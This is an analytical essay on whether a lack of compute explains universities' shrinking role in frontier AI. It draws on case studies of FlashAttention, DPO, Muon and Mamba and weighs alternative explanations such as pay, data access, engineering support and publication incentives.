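How much a group can learn from small tests depends on how precisely it can measure. Suppose a new method has a gain of 0.71 at 10^18 operations, meaning it is worse than the old one. It breaks even at 10^19, reaches 1.41 at 10^20, and keeps growing by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 operations, the gain would be about 8. Four A100s could run all three small tests in about three days, and the trend would show that a method that looked like a failure in the smallest test improves with scale.

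If the measurements at the two ends are each off by 20%, the prediction for the large run can fall anywhere from 2.6 to 24, depending on the direction of the errors. Such errors are easy to make, because mismeasuring the model's remaining prediction error by about 2% puts the gain off by 20%.

Poor tuning is a common reason that good ideas look bad in small experiments. Before training, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues from Meta and New York University found that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. About 8% of the settings they sampled came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28% for one with 134 million. Someone who tries four settings at random would therefore have about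 a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one.

Other researchers had concluded that trends from models with fewer than about 100 million parameters are unreliable, but Lourie and colleagues argue that most people don't tune these models enough to see the trends. They couldn't fit a reliable trend with 16 hyperparameter settings per model size, but with 256 they got an accurate one from models as small as 4 million parameters. Models that small train in under an hour on one GPU, so four GPUs could finish 256 runs in less than three days.

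Lourie and colleagues then used the approach to decide where in a transformer to put the normalization step, a question that had taken the field years to settle. Their small experiments favored the placement that works better as models grow. This is encouraging for universities because the method relies on patience and careful experimental design instead of expensive chips. But the researchers already knew the answer, so this was a weaker test than predicting something unknown. They also warn that small errors compound, which puts a statistical limit on precise extrapolation, and that their method may not suit research on data.

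Small groups may find their largest gains in data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained models on seven public datasets with seven published training recipes, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They report that at 10^19 operations, about seven hours on four A100s, better data had brought a gain of 12 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so if data matters as much as this paper and Epoch AI's essay suggest, the share they assign to scale-dependent methods is too high.

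Small tests of data filtering can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating its value at scale. Patel and his co-author suggest that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. A university group could find a filter that doubles the efficiency of every model it has the compute to train, and have no way to check whether the filter would make a frontier model worse.

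## Ideas that began outside the big labs, and how they reached frontier models

A method can take little compute to invent but a lot to prove, so we can't tell from the compute used for its first paper where a group with few chips gets stuck. An idea goes through roughly four steps to reach a frontier model. The first is invention. The second is validation, a test against a well-tuned rival, usually on small models. The third is scaling, when someone tries the method in far larger runs and fixes what breaks. The last is integration into the software a developer uses for its main training runs. People outside the big labs have often managed the first two steps, and companies have usually done the third.

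### Academic methods inside two leading models

Barnett labels each of the 36 methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by the sector of its inventors. Seven of them (19%) are academic, compared with the 1% of notable models that universities built alone in 2025. The table lists these seven and how long their reported experiments would take on four A100s running at a third of peak speed.

| Method | Year | What it does | Time on four A100s |
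|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Divides work among threads inside a GPU | Negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into tokens | 6 hours |
| AdamW | 2017 | Decides how to adjust the model at each training step | 12 hours |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside the model at a steady size | 4 days |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 17 days |
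| Context parallelism | 2023 | Spreads one long text over many chips | 27 days |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Finishes training on a small set of better text | over 9 years |

A typical university group could have afforded the first five, but probably not the last two. The context parallelism work used hardware equivalent to about 1,280 A100s, and the annealing result came from a large collaboration that included company researchers.

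Barnett's labels are rough. Barnett counts LLM.int8(), a way to run models with less precise numbers, as industrial, but its lead inventor, Tim Dettmers, was then a doctoral student at the University of Washington working with people at Meta. Counting methods also gives each one equal weight, yet Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the gain they measured to the transformer and the Chinchilla balance, which both came from Google's labs. Academia's share of useful methods is well above its share of models, but it may be much lower than 19% if we weight methods by how much compute they save.

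### FlashAttention

Attention scores every token against every other, so a text of N tokens produces an N × N table. GPU programs used to write this table to the chip's main memory, which on an A100 moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The chip also has a memory about ten times faster, but it holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the A100's 108 processors. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) computes the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory and never writes the whole table to main memory.

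Turning scores into weights means dividing by a total for the entire row, which isn't known until the last block. Dao and colleagues therefore kept a running total and the largest score so far for each row, and corrected the partial answer as each block arrived. Training uses the table again to work out how to adjust the model, and they recomputed it in blocks instead of storing it.

On a medium-sized GPT-2 model, FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time for one pass from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, though the GPU did about 13% more arithmetic. By a measure of progress that counts operations, like the one Gundlach and colleagues used, FlashAttention would therefore be slightly worse than standard attention, even though it is almost six times as fast.

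Most of FlashAttention's inventors were at Stanford. They started from attention code that Nvidia had published, and they thank its author for explaining it to them. Government grants, company sponsors and cloud credits paid for the work. Their main training comparisons ran on eight A100s. The reported times for six GPT-2 runs total about 56 days, with about 47 spent on the two rival programs and about ten on FlashAttention. A group with half as many GPUs would have needed nearly four months for those comparisons, but it could have measured the speed of attention itself on one GPU.

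FlashAttention gives the same answer as ordinary attention, so nobody had to train a large model to find out whether quality would suffer. Barnett lists it among the methods in Llama 3, and *GatedFWA* (2025), a paper on a later attention method, describes it as the default in modern language-model software.

Integration, however, has never finished. Each GPU generation moves the bottleneck, so each has needed a new version of the attention code, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The fourth version, for Nvidia's B200, runs 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's closed-source equivalent.

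AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), coding agents wrote new attention programs for the two latest GPU generations. On the H100's generation, the agents' program was faster than Nvidia's on 111 of the 145 test cases that both could run, and faster on average than FlashAttention-3. The researchers timed the programs on a single GPU. The agents got these results with very little experiment compute, though they were speeding up a known algorithm and had an exact answer to check against.

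### Direct preference optimization

Developers turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant partly by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They usually trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then used reinforcement learning to push the first model toward answers the reward model scored highly. This requires running several models at once, and the main model has to keep generating new text during training.

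Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. The standard goal is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. Under that goal, the best possible model gives each answer this probability:

new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

The number β sets the penalty for drifting, and Z depends only on the question. Solving for the reward gives

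reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for two answers to the same question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference then depends only on probabilities the model already produces, so developers can train directly on the human choices.

For example, with β at 0.1, before training, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the answer they actually chose. If training raises the log probability of that answer by 5 and lowers that of the other answer by 5, the difference in reward is 0.1 × 10, or 1, and the predicted chance rises to 73%. Training adjusts the model so that these predictions match the choices in the data.

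All six inventors were at Stanford, and one was also at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research institute. They report that a Stanford center supplied part of the compute, but not how many GPUs they used. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters. On a summarization task, GPT-4 rated their model's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the older method. In a separate test, human judges chose their model's summaries over the older method's 58% of the time. Their dialogue test was weaker because they had no good model to compare against. They couldn't get a public model trained with the older method to outperform the same model before that training.

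"Direct Preference Optimization" relied heavily on other people's compute. It used models that others had trained, 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had released, and GPT-4 as the main judge. Rafailov and colleagues left much larger models for future work. Meta later applied the method to models of up to 405 billion parameters, according to its technical report on Llama 3. Meta also tried the older kind of reinforcement learning and found that it took more compute at that size and performed worse.

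### Muon

AdamW, the academic method from 2017, was for years the standard optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. In *Muon optimizer*, Keller Jordan credits seven people with a newer one, Muon, and claims that a model trained with it learns over 30% more from the same data for less than 3% extra running time. Jordan was working outside both universities and the big labs, and has since joined OpenAI. Two of the others were at MIT. Another, Yuchen Jin, co-founded a company that rents out GPUs, and he paid for most of the time on H100 GPUs.

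A model stores most of its parameters in large tables called matrices. At each step, the proposed change to a matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so the model keeps learning along the same few directions. Muon evens out their strengths by applying a polynomial to the proposed change five times. With Jordan's settings, directions with strengths of 1 and 0.01 both come out at about 0.7. Equalizing the strengths exactly would be slow, but the polynomial requires only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well.

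The group developed the Muon optimizer in a public speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-style model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. The blogger varunneal reports that the record has fallen from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes, partly because people kept refining Muon. A contest is a good test of an optimizer because competitors have already tuned the method it has to beat. Jordan is skeptical of optimizer papers and has said he only trusts speedruns.

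The early tests were small. The table compares the group's main test of a larger model with two later runs by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimates are based on six operations per active parameter per token.

| Run | Who ran it | Operations | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 1.5 billion parameters | Jordan's group | about 10^20 | 3 days |
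| Moonlight, 3 billion active parameters | Moonshot AI | about 10^23 | 8 years |
| Kimi K2, 32 billion active parameters | Moonshot AI | about 3 × 10^24 | over 200 years |

Muon didn't work at scale straight away. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot modified it to shrink parameters gradually, as AdamW does, and to rescale the updates to different parts of the model. Jianlin Su, who had earlier invented rotary encoding, was one of the Moonshot researchers on the project.

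Muon was also hard to run quickly on large clusters. Jordan had estimated that it would add only about 0.5% to the arithmetic of a run like that of the largest Llama 3 model. *Dion* (2025), which introduced another optimizer, pointed out that this estimate assumes no chip repeats another's work. In that run, Meta divided the model's parameters so that a matrix was spread over as many as 1,024 GPUs, and the existing Muon software couldn't avoid repeated work among them. If all 1,024 did the whole calculation, Muon would add about five times the arithmetic of the rest of the training.

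Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, attribute Moonshot's success partly to luck. The training software of the time happened to store parameters in a way that suited Muon, and Moonshot's design kept most matrices small and spread the work naturally across its machines. The team, from New York University, Princeton, Yale, Nvidia and Microsoft, includes Tri Dao, the first author of the FlashAttention paper. For a 7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, they reduced the overhead of Muon's step from 26 times AdamW's to four times. This was useful work on integration, even though no one could have scaled Muon on four GPUs.

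Later training runs have largely confirmed that Muon works in big models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that it matched or beat AdamW in runs of about 5 × 10^22 operations. Besides Kimi K2, leading models trained with Muon include GLM-5, from another Chinese developer, according to Amsel and colleagues. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's.

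The size of the gain is less certain. In *AdamW or Muon?*, the blogger lucaslingle cites Moonshot's finding that Muon roughly doubles compute efficiency. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* (2025), which compared many optimizers against carefully tuned baselines, found smaller gains than the optimizers' inventors had claimed, and these shrank to about 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A university group could repeat this comparison but not Moonshot's study, so it would have trouble finding out which result is closer to the truth for a frontier model.

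### Mamba

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead updates a fixed-size summary at each token, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length. In Mamba, which Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao of Princeton published in December 2023, how the summary is updated also depends on the current token, so the model can selectively keep or drop information.

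Mamba isn't a purely academic case, because both its inventors also worked at companies, Gu at Cartesia and Dao at Together AI. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. That took about 5 × 10^21 operations, equivalent to four and a half months on four A100s. An ordinary academic project would have had just about enough compute for that one run, with none left for failed runs or comparisons.

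Nvidia has since used Mamba layers in much larger models. Its Nemotron Nano V3 has 30 billion parameters, and the version in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* was trained on 3 trillion tokens. It mixes Mamba layers with ordinary attention, so Mamba has so far supplemented the transformer instead of replacing it. The paper's experiments also showed that Muon does worse than AdamW on one kind of parameter found only in the Mamba layers. Small groups could have developed Mamba or Muon, but few could have discovered how the two behave together in a large model.

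### Methods from companies with large compute

The transformer came from Google, but Google's chips don't explain why, since a university could have paid to invent and validate it. Compute became essential only later, when developers found out how much transformers improved with size.

In the early 1990s, academics proposed the basic idea of mixture-of-experts, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. This was long before it was useful for language models, and companies developed the modern versions. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind DeepSeek's version took about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, or nine years on four A100s. DeepSeek may have used more compute than it needed, but the gain seems to grow with scale, so a small test would have understated it.

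Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the patterns behind successful attempts. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, and DeepSeek published a detailed account of its own version, R1, in early 2025. But in 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google had already trained a 6-billion-parameter model on its own written solutions, using only the ones that reached the right answer.

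This method depends heavily on the starting model. If a model solves a hard problem once in 5,000 attempts, a group that generates 5,000 solutions gets about one success to learn from, compared with about 1,000 if the model solves it once in five. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. A university couldn't have made such a model, and academics had trouble even seeing how well the idea worked until companies released strong models that they could download and use to study it.

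### Where scarce compute stopped the academics

A lack of compute barely hindered work on FlashAttention. With DPO, Muon and Mamba, it kept the inventors from scaling up their methods. It hindered work on mixture-of-experts and reasoning at an earlier stage, because small tests couldn't show most of the benefit.

Companies were quick to scale up the methods that succeeded. Muon set its first record in the training contest in October 2024, and Moonshot published its large-scale tests of the method the following February. Meta released the first Llama 3 models, which used DPO, less than a year after the DPO paper. A company with a cluster may pick up a promising public idea within months, so the field loses little time, although the outsiders lose some control and perhaps some credit.

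But the inventors' work reached frontier models only because someone else used compute to test it at scale. If companies can run 20 large tests of outside ideas a year and one idea in ten succeeds, they will adopt two a year whether outsiders offer 200 ideas or 2,000, unless the extra labor also helps them pick better candidates. Careful small experiments help with this, and so do public contests like the one that produced Muon. With a fixed number of large tests, more research labor could therefore still speed up progress, but probably much less than proportionally.

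### The ideas that nobody traces

These cases are a biased sample because all of them are successes, and failed optimizers rarely have their histories written. They show that small groups can invent methods that frontier developers use, but not how often this happens. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* suggests that disappointing results are common for optimizers. Colin Raffel, a University of Toronto researcher who used to work at Google, co-wrote a study five years ago in which most published improvements to the transformer did nothing when his team tried them in a new code base. Raffel names two exceptions that have lasted: mixture-of-experts, and SwiGLU, which changes the transformer's inner layers. The versions of both now in use came from companies.

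We can't estimate the value of an extra researcher without knowing how many attempts each success took in universities and in companies, and neither sector publishes that. Barnett's catalog has 14 methods from 2023 and 2024, two of them academic. Those two could be a poor return on thousands of person-years or a decent one, depending on how many person-years companies put into the other 12.

There is no record of methods that look useless in small tests but would help a frontier run. If there are many of these, the short delays in the Muon and DPO cases are misleading, because both methods looked good early enough for a company to notice.

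OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may have found some of these methods before the outsiders did, or may rely on other academic ideas without saying so. Because of company secrecy, there is no good way to tell which is more common.

Crediting an idea to one group can overstate its contribution, even in a documented case. A few months before FlashAttention, two company researchers, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats, published another way to compute attention with much less memory. Their experiments took only about 2 × 10^18 operations, the smallest non-negligible total in Barnett's catalog. Dao and colleagues thank them for discussing their method. If several people were already close to the same idea, the field might have had something like FlashAttention fairly soon without Dao's group.

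### Whether academic work should be judged by the frontier

In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) rejects the idea that university research matters only if companies use it. He argues that most people who work with AI do so at fairly small scale, so a method that reliably helps them is useful even if it does nothing for the largest models. He also thinks that getting the same performance at lower cost is worth celebrating, and that working with little compute sometimes forces people to find methods that scale. He considers the failure of methods in new settings a general weakness of deep learning, where success often depends on seemingly trivial details of the code.

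His more basic objection is that much academic work has other goals. His lab has often deliberately chosen projects of no use to industry. One aimed to let scattered communities build powerful models together without a large company. More recently he has worked on the risks of AI, and he describes this work as often opposed to what industry wants.

This is a good argument against treating the frontier as a test of whether academic research is worthwhile. It also shows that some university researchers deliberately avoid the frontier. But Raffel attributes academics' small-scale work to the cost of working at the frontier, and doesn't claim that they prefer it. He suggests that people who want to improve frontier models consider whether they could do it better inside a company.

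## Other explanations: salaries, data, engineering support and incentives

Many academics have taken the route Raffel suggests and moved to companies. Their departure alone could explain why universities now produce so little frontier AI. Universities also have less data and fewer engineers than companies, and they reward different kinds of work. The argument that research labor stalls without compute holds only if all of these differences matter little. To test that, we need evidence that would differ depending on whether compute or something else caused the decline.

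### Higher pay and the people who left

Companies may have outbid universities for the best researchers. Universities would then still have many AI researchers, but few who could make a frontier advance.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links publication records to US Census data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers. In 2021 a researcher at the 99th percentile of earnings made about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. In 2001 the figures were $595,000 and $301,000, so the gap grew from about twofold to about fivefold. Average pay differed much less. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 in academia, and women averaged $113,000 and $77,000. The data end a year before ChatGPT's release. Companies have since made very large offers to new graduates, according to Fortune's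 *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Today's gap is therefore probably wider.

More academics left as pay rose. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers leaving universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% between about 2010 and the early 2020s. Over five years, a department would lose about 11% of its people at the lower rate and 16% at the higher one. Among researchers under 40, the annual rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. By 2019, 68% of AI researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. "Industry" here means any employer other than a college or training school, including hospitals.

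By a rough calculation, academia's falling share of AI researchers could explain only part of its decline. In 2001 universities had about 1.1 AI researchers for every one working elsewhere, and in 2019 they had about 0.5, so their relative headcount fell by a factor of 2.3. Academia's share of the largest models fell from about 65% to 10%, so its output relative to everyone else's fell by a factor of about 17. If output simply followed headcount, something else would have to explain the remaining factor of seven. The fall in models began in the early 2010s, and some of the shift in headcount presumably came before then, so headcount probably explains even less.

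Pay could explain the sevenfold difference if the people who left were much better researchers than those who stayed. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026), Miserocchi, Noray and Wu followed about 150,000 people who had published at computer science conferences. On average, about 7% of graduates went to one of six big technology companies, and those with one more AI paper were 0.5 percentage points more likely to do so. On that estimate, a graduate with five more papers than a classmate has roughly a 10% chance instead of a 7% chance. So companies do hire stronger publishers, but this selection is far too weak to explain a sevenfold difference. The estimate may understate the selection, because papers are a crude measure of talent and the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

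Researchers who leave also publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that, three years after the move, those who left wrote 64% fewer papers than similar people who had moved between universities, and received about six times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to the six companies reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,050 a year. That is equivalent to roughly 9% of the 11,600 or so papers a year that the eight conferences in Hao and colleagues' study accepted, though the two counts cover different conferences. The estimate of 1,050 is too high if researchers wrote more than usual just before moving, in the hope of a job offer.

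Miserocchi and colleagues report that researchers who joined the six companies produced more AI papers in the most-cited tenth after the move, while their highly cited work in other areas of computer science declined. This suggests that a company's resources matter as well as the people it hires. But a study of 143,000 researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), cited in the literature survey *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), found that people produce less cited and less novel science the longer they stay in industry. Neither result separates the effect of chips from the effects of data, engineers and new colleagues.

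If the loss of people were the main cause, universities should have lost ground about equally in every topic the leavers worked on, including theory and small-scale work, whereas a lack of compute should have hurt them mostly in compute-heavy topics. Besiroglu and colleagues' word counts fit the compute explanation better, since purely academic papers lost the most ground in topics where abstracts used more large-scale computing terms. But companies probably recruit hardest in those same topics, so the pattern is only mild evidence against the pay explanation.

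Some researchers work for both a university and a company. Fortune reports that before ChatGPT, big corporate labs often let established professors keep a part-time university post, which gave their students some contact with company research. Professors disagree about whether these arrangements have become rarer. If they have, universities have lost some of the benefit from industry that used to make up for low pay and few chips.

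### New PhDs have begun to turn back

The flow of new graduates has recently changed direction. The table shows where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada found work in selected years. Stanford HAI reports these figures from an annual survey of computing departments.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
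| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Stanford HAI also gives industry's 2024 share as 62.75%. That figure seems to include graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in some other situation.

Between 2022 and 2024 the number of graduates in these three sectors rose by 80, and 66 of the extra graduates went to academia. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against a brain drain. A less optimistic reading is that companies kept hiring about 280 a year and the extra graduates went where there were jobs. Some of those academic jobs may be short postdoctoral posts.

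Slow hiring may have held universities back more than salaries did. A report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described by Inside Higher Ed, found that AI experts were still interested in academic careers but universities had been slow to hire them. Universities have since hired many more, and the number of AI faculty has nearly doubled in a decade, according to the position paper *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025).

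The return may not last. In *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed young scientists and found that barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The survey covers science in general, so AI researchers may differ.

Universities did not run short of new AI PhDs in absolute terms while their share of the largest models collapsed. They recruited 72 in 2010 and 61 in 2020. But the pay explanation depends on whether the later recruits were as good as the earlier ones, which these counts don't show.

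If academia's main problem was losing talent, its share of frontier methods should start to recover as the newly arrived graduates set up their own groups, even if those groups have few chips. If the main problem was a lack of compute, the graduates will mostly write papers on smaller-scale topics. Only one of the 95 notable models of 2025 was academic, but this isn't evidence either way, because graduates who took academic jobs in 2024 had barely started.

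### Data that universities can't get

A company with a popular chatbot can learn from its users' conversations. It can also pay people to write and grade answers, and license copyrighted text from publishers. Universities can do little of this at scale.

In *State of play of AI progress*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that work on data underlies most algorithmic progress. He says labs commonly pay between thousands and millions of dollars for training data that looks practically identical to the questions in a public benchmark. A university group could afford the bottom of that range but not the top.

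Some valuable data is cheap to make. While developing the model Tülu 3, Lambert's team found that a small set of computer-generated examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find. A team with enough compute to train on many candidate datasets will make more lucky finds, so part of a rich lab's advantage in data may come from its chips.

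*What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, a policy essay from the think tank Brookings, illustrates companies' data advantage with the roughly 100 billion messages that people sent each day on WhatsApp in 2020. This is a poor example because encryption hides the contents of those messages from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Chatbot conversations are much more useful for training, but companies had few of them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Academia had already lost most of its share of large models by then, so this kind of data can't have caused the original decline.

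Data was not the obstacle in the early years either. ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled images, was publicly available to researchers from 2009. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, used it to win the leading image-recognition contest by a large margin. A year later Google bought their startup and all three moved there. The move mainly changed their pay, chips and colleagues.

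Private data does not seem to be the main obstacle for universities. If it were, they should do best in pre-training, where a group can download large public collections of text, and worst in post-training, where companies have conversations and paid annotations that nobody else can see. But Hao and colleagues' mostly academic sample has nearly three times as many papers on post-training as on pre-training, the stage with the best public data and the largest compute bills.

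Data may matter more now than it did in 2012. Companies filter their pre-training text heavily and keep the results secret, so outsiders can't measure how much better that text is than the public collections. For assistants and reasoning models made since 2023, a lack of private data could hold back even a university that had enough chips.

### Engineers and short grants

A large training run needs people whose main job is to keep it going. Lambert says Llama 3 was trained on 16,000 GPUs. If, for illustration, each GPU failed on average once in five years, a run that size would have about nine failures a day. A group with four GPUs would see a failure about every 15 months and could restart the job by hand. The larger run needs engineers to write software that saves the model's progress, finds the faulty chip and restarts the run without it, and to be on call when that software breaks.

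University groups are badly organized for running large training jobs. Their projects are small and last about five months on average. Doctoral students who learn to run such jobs usually graduate within a few years and take the skill with them, often to a company. Grants that last a few years make it hard to offer permanent posts to engineers who could earn much more in industry.

Several researchers complained about a lack of engineering support to Gelles et al., whose survey invited comments on a proposed national computing resource. One wanted "technical staff who can manage the transition and guide development", because moving code to a new cluster takes time. Two members of the survey team told AIhub, in *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), that a large government computer with limited technical support wouldn't be enough. Yet when Gelles et al. asked which kinds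 of government help would be useful, 148 people chose technical staff, compared with 268 for compute and 325 for grants, though a researcher with only four GPUs has little need for technical staff.

If a lack of engineers were the obstacle, a university that acquired a large cluster but no staff to run it would gain little. Better free software should also have narrowed the gap, since any university can download PyTorch and FlashAttention. The gap widened instead, but this is only weak evidence against the engineering explanation, because companies' training runs grew quickly, perhaps faster than free tools improved.

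A lack of engineering support also doesn't explain why academia's share shrank in the early years. The transformer paper's experiments ran on one machine with eight GPUs, which a good student could manage. Engineering became a serious obstacle only once leading models needed hundreds or thousands of chips.

Engineers are a kind of research labor, so a university that lacks them is short of both labor and compute, and isn't an example of plentiful labor with scarce compute. If engineering explains much of academia's shortfall, the lesson for forecasts is almost the opposite of the usual one, because AI systems are already good at some engineering work. For example, coding agents wrote attention programs that run faster than Nvidia's, with very little compute for experiments.

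### What academic careers reward

Academics get jobs, grants and promotions largely for publishing papers, and the pressure to publish has grown. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* reports that AI faculty publish over 4.5 papers a year on average, double the number a decade ago and more than twice as many as faculty in other areas of computer science. A professor who spends two years helping to build one model may fall behind colleagues who publish nine papers in that time.

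Students have an even stronger reason to avoid big shared projects. A doctoral student usually needs first-author papers, and a paper has only one first author, or two or three if the authors agree to share the position. By Hao and colleagues' figures, an average paper takes about two person-years, so twenty students could write ten papers in a year, with ten first authors. If they all worked on one model, they would probably write one large paper, and most of them would be in the middle of its author list.

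Companies help sustain these incentives by hiring on the basis of papers. Miserocchi and colleagues studied people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, comparing those whose papers were accepted with similar people whose papers were rejected and adjusting for reviewers' scores. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six big companies by about 3 percentage points within a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. A student who hopes to work on frontier models at a company therefore has a good reason to write conference papers first.

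Researchers depend on papers much less once a company hires them. The share of papers with industry funding at the leading AI conferences has fallen by 14% since 2020, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which suggests that big companies may be using their own channels instead. An engineer can get a bonus for spending six months making a known method work on more chips, even though conference reviewers wouldn't consider that work new.

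In *The Center of AI Has Moved, Academia Has Not*, the blogger hendrydong argues that publication culture, as well as a lack of compute, holds academics back. In the blogger's view, clever people spend their best hours pleasing reviewers and avoiding rejection when they could be asking bigger questions. The post is a short opinion piece without data, but some evidence fits its argument. Raffel's team found that most published improvements to the transformer did not improve performance in a new code base, as we would expect if the field rewards new methods more than careful tests of old ones. But rewarding new methods may also encourage invention. Miserocchi and colleagues cite a study in which academics were more likely than company researchers to produce novel work.

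Unlike a shortage of compute, incentives of this kind would hold universities back even in work that needs little compute, if it was slow, shared and unglamorous, such as cleaning data or tuning old methods for a fair comparison. It would be useful to know whether universities are weak in these areas, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Students also needed first-author papers in 2010, when universities built most of the largest models, so incentives alone probably don't explain the decline. At that time one student could train a leading model and write a paper about it. The need for first-author papers began to conflict with frontier work when leading models came to require large teams. Incentives made the growth of training runs more damaging to universities, but universities would probably have kept up well enough if the runs had stayed small.

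Peer review can also put researchers with few chips at a disadvantage. One respondent told Gelles et al. that papers often get rejected for limited experiments "which were in fact limited because of a lack of compute". A student with four GPUs who knows this has a reason to choose a topic that needs no more.

### What researchers said they were short of

From late spring to July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Gelles et al. at CSET surveyed AI researchers about what limited their work. They listed about 27,000 people at US institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences between 2016 and 2021, and added about 3,900 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, a response rate below 2% if everyone on the list was invited. About two-thirds of the complete responses came from academics and 29% from people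 in industry.

| | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated very or extremely important to their most significant recent project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| Would be their first priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |

The first row isn't very informative, because hardly anyone would call skill unimportant to their best work. The second row is more informative because it concerns the effect of one more dollar. Respondents were also more likely to have rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute. Still, about 76% had revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

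Heavy users of compute were the exception. People whose projects had used the most GPU time worried most about getting enough in the future, and academics among them worried more than any other group. These respondents were the closest to frontier research, but there were too few of them for Gelles et al. to draw strong conclusions about them separately.

Industry researchers reported about the same GPU time on their most compute-intensive project as academics did, so few of them can have worked at leading labs. Only 143 respondents worked on language, about as many as on computer vision. The findings show what limited a typical American AI researcher in 2022, but they are weak evidence of what limits progress at the frontier.

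Even so, the answers weaken the argument that universities have abundant labor and scarce compute. If they did, their researchers should want chips first, since in the economic models an extra chip adds 10 to 23 times as much at a university as at a well-equipped lab. But more than half of these researchers would have spent the extra money on people, and only about a fifth on compute. One possible reason is that academics don't feel they have abundant labor, because their groups are small and good students are scarce. Another is that four GPUs are nearly enough for the topics they have chosen.

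The second reason probably explains a good deal. One respondent to Gelles et al. reported deliberately choosing projects that a lack of compute wouldn't block, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. Researchers who wanted to do pre-training in 2018 but couldn't afford it may well have changed topics or gone to a company by the time of the survey. Either way, their frustration would be missing from the results. Asking people which topic they would choose if they had a thousand GPUs would have been a better way to measure the effect of compute.

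Requests for chips give a different impression from the survey. Brookings reports that Canadian academics' demand for GPUs on their national computing platform rose 25-fold after 2013, and that in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. People ask for more than they need when they expect to get only a fraction, so the true shortage was probably smaller. But demand is unlikely to have risen 25-fold if researchers didn't much care about compute.

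### How compute, talent and money feed one another

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes AI research as having moved to private labs with privileged access to "data, compute, and engineering talent". Most accounts group these together, with good reason, because each helps a lab get the others.

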